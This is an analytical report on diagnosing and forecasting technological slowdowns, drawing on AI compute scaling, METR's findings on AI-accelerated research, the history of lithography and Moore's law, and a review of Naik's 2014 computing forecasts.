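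Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and even the lowest shows no slowdown. When METR included models from other developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that about 80 percent came from AI helping with the research, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. In the identity of effort times productivity, this help counts as higher productivity if effort includes only human researchers. If effort also includes the computing that runs their AI assistants, some of the acceleration comes from more effort.

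In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the rest concerns tasks with clear right answers, and progress on vaguer work could be slower.

The people who said in 2024 that AI had hit a wall were right that extra spending on pre-training had become a poor investment. But this didn't mean that AI as a whole would slow down, because developers had other ways to improve their models and soon spent heavily on those methods.

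### Models that companies hold back

Most outsiders judge AI progress by the models that companies release, and by late 2026 this had become a poor measure. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones but were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

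A growing delay between finishing models and releasing them would look like slower progress. Suppose a company used to release its models three months after finishing them, and a year later it waits nine months. Its public models would gain only six months' worth of progress in that year, even if its researchers kept their old pace.

The sources are anonymous, and employees may exaggerate the power of their own models. But the Riemann proof, which came from an unreleased model, supports their claims. OpenAI also told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic had already delayed pre-training for one model to improve security. Delaying training, unlike delaying a release, slows the technology itself, but the cause is neither weak demand nor physical difficulty.

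Chinese developers faced a different obstacle in November 2026, when new American rules restricted their use of data centres abroad, where many had been renting advanced chips. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expected the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still improved as much as before, Moonshot's rate of progress would fall by at least half.

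Anthropic and OpenAI were also making it harder for rivals to train models on their models' answers, a technique called distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) blames this crackdown and the US chip curbs for delays to GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from another Chinese developer, Z.AI.

American companies could serve as the comparison group. If Chinese releases slow down from late 2026 while American models keep improving, the restrictions on chips and distillation are the most likely reason. The comparison can't show how much each restriction contributed, because both tightened at about the same time. American companies may also be delaying releases for safety, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

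### A forecast of slower growth after 2028

A more careful argument for a slowdown concerns the future. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, forecasts that training compute will grow much more slowly once companies can no longer multiply their spending. The argument starts from

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

and applies it to the largest systems for training AI.

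| Year | Largest training system | Calculations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 7 × 10¹⁸ | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projected | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projected | | $770 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, compute grew about 3.55-fold a year, doubling every six or seven months. Compute per dollar grew only about 1.4-fold a year, and the rest of the growth came from higher spending. Nesov considered spending of $140 billion borderline plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI had first become a transformative commercial success. If spending levels off, compute will grow 1.4-fold a year, doubling about every two years. The 2,000-fold increase that Nesov expects between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years to repeat.

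In this report's terms, that is a cost limit. No law of nature prevents a $770 billion system, but someone has to expect it to earn back its cost. The forecast therefore depends on demand, though it does not require buyers to be satisfied with the models they have.

Paying for a $140 billion system over five years would take roughly $28 billion a year in revenue, before electricity and staff. Anthropic's revenue ran at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so one company could conceivably carry that cost, though Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. A $770 billion system would cost $154 billion a year, more than the roughly $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning in July, according to Todd.

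Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That exceeds Nesov's figure for 2030, but it is spread over many years and must pay for serving customers as well as training models. The commitments show what Anthropic expects to earn, but such expectations can be wrong, as those of telecoms companies were in 1999.

### Other limits that could arrive at the same time

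Construction times, as well as funding, could slow the growth of training compute around 2028. Epoch AI describes this constraint in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The largest AI supercomputer at the time of writing needed about 300 megawatts, and sites that need more than a gigawatt usually take several years to build. Epoch AI estimated that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. More funding can help, but it can't eliminate these delays.

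A commenter on Nesov's post estimated growth in compute from the supply of chips instead of from spending. In this estimate, compute grows about 1.56-fold a year after the boom, because factories keep making 1.3 times as much chip area each year and each square millimetre does 1.2 times as much work. Nesov thought this was also plausible if investment kept growing by about 10 percent a year. Another commenter worried that even 1.4-fold growth was optimistic, since chipmakers' research budgets would probably stop growing if spending on chips did.

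Lower chip prices would help only once. Nesov calculated that removing nearly all of Nvidia's profit margin would cut the cost of a training system by about 60 percent, which would save less than three of the 22 years.

Text could run short as well. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model that each token uses. If the best design needs r tokens per parameter, then

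tokens needed = √(r × compute / 6)

Many large models now use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which saves compute but requires more training text. Nesov suggests that r, the number of training tokens per active parameter, might be about 240 for such a model. A $140 billion system could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ calculations, which would require about 1,400 trillion tokens. Developers had disclosed training sets of up to 40 trillion. Repeating text about five times works nearly as well as finding new text, and up to 15 repetitions still help somewhat, but the total would still fall short of 1,400 trillion. This is a limit of an approach, because video, text written by other models, or methods that learn more from each word might overcome it.

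Nesov also doubted that reasoning training could make up for slower pre-training. In one experiment, models with this training did better than the original models when both had only a few attempts at each problem. The original models overtook them at somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, which suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities easier to reach. Nesov expected the question to be largely settled by 2028. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make it much less likely that his doubt was right, although outsiders can't tell which stage of training produced them.

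### What would confirm the forecast

If training compute does slow down, spending and chip prices should help to identify the cause.

| Main cause | Spending on the largest systems | Chips and data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Companies cannot justify the cost | Stops growing after revenue disappoints | Chip prices and profit margins fall, and some capacity stands idle |
| Factories or construction cannot keep up | Stays high or keeps rising | Prices rise and buyers wait longer |
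| Too little text | Keeps rising, but less of it goes to pre-training on text | Demand remains strong for other kinds of training |
| Government restrictions | Falls mainly in the countries they cover | Chips remain available elsewhere |

Nesov's explanation predicts the first row. The earliest test is whether any company has begun to build a system costing about $140 billion by 2027 or 2028. In late 2026 the evidence was closer to the second row, since Anthropic was paying extra for computing at short notice and AI had already made memory chips scarce. The main evidence for the first row is Anthropic's slower revenue growth, but one quarter of data is not enough to judge by.

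Progress in AI models would probably slow later than spending. Developers need time to learn how to use a bigger system well, and they can keep finding better methods on the machines they already own. One commenter guessed that if growth in compute slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. That guess predates METR's finding that AI now does much of the research. This could lengthen the delay if AI finds better methods without more compute, or shorten it if AI researchers need ever more compute. If progress slowed while spending on training was still multiplying, a shortage of money could not be the reason.

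## Turning the diagnosis into a forecast

The six checks rarely all point the same way, so a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each one. Bayes' rule does this by multiplying odds. For two competing explanations,

final odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio for each observation

A likelihood ratio is the chance of making an observation if the first explanation is true, divided by the chance of making it if the second is true. A ratio of 4 is fairly good evidence for the first explanation, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence for either.

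### An invented example

Suppose, in an invented example, that an analyst thinks technical difficulty and weak demand are equally likely to explain why a product slowed down. The analyst then learns that top models still sell at a high premium, profit margins have held up and research effort is still rising.

| Observation | Chance if the cause is difficulty | Chance if the cause is weak demand | Likelihood ratio on its own | Likelihood ratio given the rows above |
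|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top models keep their premium | 80% | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| Profit margins hold up | 80% | 40% | 2 | 1.2 |
| Research effort keeps rising | 60% | 20% | 3 | 2 |
| All three together | | | 24 | 9.6 |

Multiplying the separate ratios gives odds of 24 to 1 in favour of difficulty, or a probability of 96 percent. This is too high, because the observations are not independent. A high premium on top models helps keep margins up, and profitable firms can afford more research.

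The analyst can correct this by asking how much each observation adds given the earlier ones. Among products whose top models keep their premium, suppose margins hold up in 90 percent of the cases caused by difficulty and 75 percent of those caused by weak demand. The ratio for margins is only 1.2. If, among the cases where margins hold up, research effort also rises in 70 percent of those caused by difficulty and 35 percent of those caused by weak demand, the ratio for research effort is 2. The odds in favor of difficulty fall to 9.6 to 1, a probability of about 91 percent, and the probability of weak demand more than doubles, from 4 to 9 percent.

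In practice, likelihood ratios are mostly guesses, since nobody has a large collection of slowdowns with known causes. It helps to try several values. If the ratio for the premium were 2 instead of 4, the corrected odds would be 4.8 to 1, a probability of 83 percent.

### Mixed causes

The calculation so far assumes a single cause. To allow for a mixture, the analyst can give equal starting chances to difficulty, weak demand and a combination of the two. The chance of making all three observations is about 50 percent under difficulty (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7) and 5 percent under weak demand (0.2 × 0.75 × 0.35). If that chance is 25 percent under the combination, the final chances are about 62 percent for difficulty alone, 31 percent for the combination and 7 percent for weak demand alone.

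A forecast should use all three explanations. Suppose the chance that the old pace returns within five years is 10 percent under difficulty, 20 percent under the combination and 50 percent under weak demand. The average, weighted by how likely each explanation is, is about 16 percent. An analyst who considered only the most likely explanation, difficulty, would forecast 10 percent.

A mixture of causes also limits how far progress can recover when only one of them is fixed. Suppose a metric's growth fell from 40 to 15 percent a year because research effort halved and research productivity dropped by a quarter. If new customers bring effort back to its old level, growth recovers to 30 percent. If a new approach restores productivity but effort stays low, growth reaches only 20 percent.

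### What ends each kind of slowdown

| Cause | What would end it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied buyers | A new use | Hard to predict. Prices may react within months, but better technology takes years |
| Limit of an approach | A new design or material | Often 3 to 11 years after the first sale, and sometimes never |
| Cost limit | A cheaper process, or buyers who will pay more | Usually gradual |
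| Weak competition | A strong new competitor | Within about a year of its arrival, if the established firm has something better ready |
| Regulation | A changed rule | At once for existing products, but years for new ones |
| Law-of-nature limit | Nothing, on that metric | Never |

A new use ends a slowdown only if its own needs keep growing. Some of Naik's readers thought online backup services such as Dropbox would revive demand for storage. Naik replied that even if such a service kept three copies of all the data people owned, total demand would only quadruple. When disk costs were falling by 35 percent a year, the capacity a dollar bought quadrupled in a little over three years. A one-time increase in demand like this delays saturation by only a few years.

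Investors can remove a cost limit by mistake. In *Supply, demand, and technological progress*, Naik argues that the technology bubble of 1998–2001 paid for research and internet infrastructure that made later products permanently cheaper, even though many investments lost money. Naik concedes that the same resources might have done more good elsewhere. One reader doubted that speculation in shares had produced much real technology.

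A competitor can have a quick effect but take a long time to appear. Intel responded to AMD's Ryzen within months, but AMD had been a weak rival for years before that. Rules can last even longer. The American ban on supersonic flight over land outlived Concorde, and after a government lifts such a ban, somebody still has to design an aircraft.

### How long a new approach takes

The best evidence on timing comes from lithography, the process of printing circuits on chips. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) examined all ten new kinds of lithography equipment that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. Each could print finer detail than the dominant equipment of its time, and chipmakers were eager for that improvement, yet some took over within a few years and others never did.

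The difference depended on whether the new equipment could work with existing masks (the stencils that carry the pattern) and resists (the light-sensitive coatings on the wafer), and on how much the old equipment could still improve.

| Masks and resists for the new equipment | Old equipment | New equipment | Time to overtake the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Little room to improve | Proximity, projection, G-line, 193 nm immersion | 3 years on average |
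| Ready | Much room to improve | I-line | 7 years |
| Not ready | Much room to improve | 248 nm, 193 nm, 157 nm | More than 11 years on average; 157 nm had not succeeded by 2009 |
| Not ready | Little room to improve | Electron beam, X-ray | Never |

These figures are less useful for forecasting than they look. Adner and Kapoor judged the old equipment's room to improve by how much it later improved, which nobody knows in advance. But they report that the industry experts they interviewed agreed on where the bottlenecks had been. There are also only ten cases, and one of the four groups contains just one.

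The history of equipment that used 248 nm light does suggest an early sign to watch for, the number of conference papers on a suitable resist. Researchers began publishing these papers in 1984, four years before the first sale. The number peaked in 1994, and sales took off as it declined, because engineers had solved the main problems. A forecaster could have followed that count at the time.

Official timetables were much too optimistic. In Knowledge at Wharton's *What makes emerging technologies click*, Kapoor recalls that industry roadmaps showed new lithography technologies arriving in three to five years. More often than not they took twice as long, and in many cases they never caught on. Heat-assisted disks took even longer to arrive. A reasonable first forecast would therefore double the official waiting time and allow for a substantial chance of failure.

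### Whether another approach always takes over

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argues that slowdowns do not last, because each approach improves exponentially until it runs out of potential and another then replaces it. Kurzweil plotted the speed per dollar of 49 famous calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Integrated circuits were the fifth approach, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950 and every two years from 1950 to 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001.

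Kurzweil gives two reasons for the acceleration. Engineers use each generation of technology to build the next, and a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money. In this report's terms, his argument implies that research productivity and research effort should both keep rising, apart from a dip when one approach replaces another.

Some of Kurzweil's forecast has held up well. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, and density growth slowed markedly from 2020. Computing kept improving through better chip designs and more efficient arithmetic, but the improvement stopped accelerating. By Nesov's figures, computing per dollar in the largest AI systems doubled about every two years from 2022 to 2026, half Kurzweil's rate for 2001. Kurzweil's proposed successors to the flat silicon chip included three-dimensional, DNA and quantum computing. Manufacturers now stack memory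 chips, but AI processors still use silicon transistors.

Kurzweil's evidence is also selective. A chart of famous computers leaves out the approaches that failed, and in lithography three of the ten approaches failed. *Technological evolution and radical* (2005), a study of 14 technologies in four markets, found no regular pattern in how one technology succeeds another. Rival technologies might overtake each other several times or never.

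Naik objects that faster processors may increase demand for storage by creating new uses for it, but only if software, networks and other components also improve. If any of them slows down, people have less reason to buy the others. Naik calls this kind of growth "highly conjunctive", because many things have to go right at once. For example, if growth needs five technologies to stay on course and each has an independent 80 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is about 33 percent.

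This argument is strong against any one route to growth but weaker against growth in general. If three independent combinations each have a 33 percent chance of success, there is a 70 percent chance that at least one succeeds. In lithography, it was much easier to predict that something would replace the old equipment than to predict what would. Electron-beam and X-ray equipment failed for lack of suitable masks and resists, which fits Naik's argument. But the G-line equipment that arrived soon afterwards could use existing masks and resists, and chips continued to shrink.

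Naik's critics also argued that people who spend less on computers will spend more on something else, which would speed up research in other fields, grow the whole economy, and eventually benefit computing too. One of them calculated the short delay described in the first section. Naik accepted that progress might stall and then resume, but thought it could resume at a quite different rate. Another reader's figures support this. The economy had kept doubling about every 15 years while computing speed doubled about every two. If computing research depended on general economic growth for its funding, computing would probably keep improving, but far more slowly than before.

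Money spent on one technology does not always help another. In the memory shortage of 2026, success in one use of computing held back another because both needed the same chips.

The critics' last argument was that new uses would restore demand. One reader suggested virtual reality, which needs far more computing power than ordinary desktop programs. But virtual-reality headsets have not reached a mass market comparable to that of personal computers.

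Machine learning did restore demand because, unlike backup services, it can use computing that grows much faster than its data. Naik explained why at the time, when a reader asked why a company with more data could not just train its model on a small sample. Naik answered that more data makes it worthwhile to use a model with more parameters. In linear regression, the standard exact solution takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, so ten times as much data could justify ten times as many parameters and 1,000 times as much computing. The increase is smaller for language models, whose training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, but growing both tenfold still takes 100 times as much.

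According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, OpenAI's revenue grew by about 200 to 300 percent in 2025 and Anthropic's by about 800 percent. Even 100 percent growth is close to unprecedented for a company that already earns several billion dollars a year.

### Whether demand set the pace of Moore's law

One of Naik's readers went further and argued that demand had always set the pace of Moore's law. Each kind of lithography can in principle print features down to the limit of its optics, so chipmakers could have gone straight to that limit. They took small steps because a big jump would have cost more, carried more risk and brought little benefit. The reader also argued that because better chips help engineers design the next ones, progress should have been faster than exponential if technology had set the pace, but it was not.

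The first part of this argument treats the optical limit as fixed. The finest detail that lithography equipment can print is

resolution = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA depends mainly on the lens, and k₁ depends mostly on the mask and resist. With the same light, the limit moves as lenses, masks and resists get better. I-line equipment, which uses 365 nm light, could at first print features of 500 nm. An improved mask lowered k₁ and brought this down to 350 nm, a 30 percent reduction, which is one whole node. Chipmakers could not have started at 350 nm, because the masks were not ready.

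Changes in demand do not explain the slow transitions either. Adner and Kapoor found that makers of processors and memory, the buyers who gain most from finer detail, consistently made up 60 to 75 percent of the industry's capital spending from 1981 to 1998. Both I-line and 248 nm equipment were slow to take over during that time.

Another explanation for the steady exponential pace is that rising research effort roughly cancelled out falling research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues found. Better design tools may well have helped, but the problems were also getting harder.

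Missed deadlines can also help distinguish weak demand from physical limits. The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* cites Marc Snir, a supercomputing expert, who observed that the industry's roadmap had been too optimistic for a decade. Promised innovations arrived years late or not at all. Companies holding back finished technology for lack of buyers would have had no reason to promise it so early. The same article reports that Intel's revenue rose only 2 percent between 2011 and 2015 while its costs climbed. That could reflect weak demand, but the delays suggest that demand was not the only problem.

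The reader was partly right about demand. Intel's new nodes arrived faster after 1994, as the market for personal computers boomed, so chipmakers could probably have moved faster before then if there had been more money in it. Demand helped determine how hard the industry tried, but how much progress a given effort produced depended on the technology.

The AI boom is the clearest test so far. Buyers have wanted much more computing since about 2023, yet chip density is still growing more slowly than it used to. Chip research takes years, so growth could still speed up in response towards the end of the decade. If it does not, the claim that demand sets the pace will be very hard to defend.

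### Naik's 2014 forecasts

In July 2014, three months after the first post, Naik considered how computing might develop over the next 10 to 15 years, assuming that Moore's law "as we know it" would end and treating technology, demand and software as the main uncertainties. In one scenario, computing slowed to the pace of other advanced industries, while in another it kept roughly its old pace.

| Naik's judgement in 2014 | What had happened by 2026 |
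|---|---|
| Consumer demand for computing is close to saturation | Largely right for home storage, uncertain for processors, and wrong for computing that people use over the internet |
| Data analysis and machine learning will be the main source of new demand | Right, and on a much larger scale than Naik described |
| Moore's law as we know it is about to end | Early for density, which stayed near its trend for about six more years |
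| In a slowdown, doubling times could lengthen to 10–25 years | Too slow. Intel processors at a given price took about six years to double in speed in the 2010s, and AI systems took about two |
| Algorithms and parallel processing will matter more in every scenario | Right |
| Entirely new kinds of computer are very unlikely to be commercially viable in 10–15 years | Right so far |

The best of these forecasts was about machine learning. Naik expected companies to use it to find patterns in their data and to offer faster searches, but did not foresee that people would pay to use the models themselves, or that this would make consumers heavy users of computing again. Buyers who had enough computing power at home may still have had a use for more computing, and someone with a five-year-old laptop can now use a great deal of it every day in a distant data centre.

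Naik made a similar mistake about storage in 2014, judging the demand for flash memory by the demand for flash drives alone. Naik saw little incentive to improve the drives, since few people wanted a bigger one and cheaper small ones would not attract many new buyers. Readers replied that phones and laptops used the same memory, and one thought that many people would pay $100 for a one-terabyte solid-state drive. Such drives reached about that price by 2019.

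Naik's general scepticism about exponential growth was least accurate about AI, where the computing power of the largest training systems more than tripled every year from 2022 to 2026. Since this growth came mostly from higher spending, it is weaker evidence about the technology than about what investors expected to earn. Naik had also described the slowdown as a possibility rather than a firm prediction. When a reader called it wildly pessimistic, Naik proposed a bet but asked for odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 because the reader was more confident.

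### Whether the checks could have done better in 2014

Naik's evidence of saturation came mostly from home users. In the 1990s Naik had a 270-megabyte disk that filled up with documents, spreadsheets and a few simple games. By 2014 Naik had 500 gigabytes and no longer worried about space, and many friends were far from filling 120 gigabytes. This is decent evidence about disks in homes, but it is little evidence about processors and none about companies.

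Comparing different groups of buyers would have helped most. In its 2009 talk, Seagate had already described machine-room operators who wanted more storage while consumers had too much. In 2011 the National Research Council named science, defence, consumer applications and business productivity as fields that would continue to depend on faster computing. A forecaster who looked at each group separately would have found that at least two, scientists and data-centre operators, were far from satisfied.

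Research spending would have supported the same conclusion. Spending on chip research was still rising in 2014, which would be unlikely if buyers had generally lost interest. An analyst could also have learned from the heat problem that clock speed was stuck for technical reasons and that further gains would come mainly from parallel chips. Those gains would have favoured uses that can divide their work among many cores. Machine learning was an obvious candidate, because in 2012 a neural network trained on two gaming graphics cards had won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

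These checks would not have revealed how large the new demand would become. OpenAI's researchers did not measure how prediction error falls with training compute until 2020, so in 2014 nobody could estimate the value of a model trained with a thousand times more compute. At most, the checks could have supported a forecast of slow growth for home computers and a separate forecast for data centres with a much wider range of outcomes.
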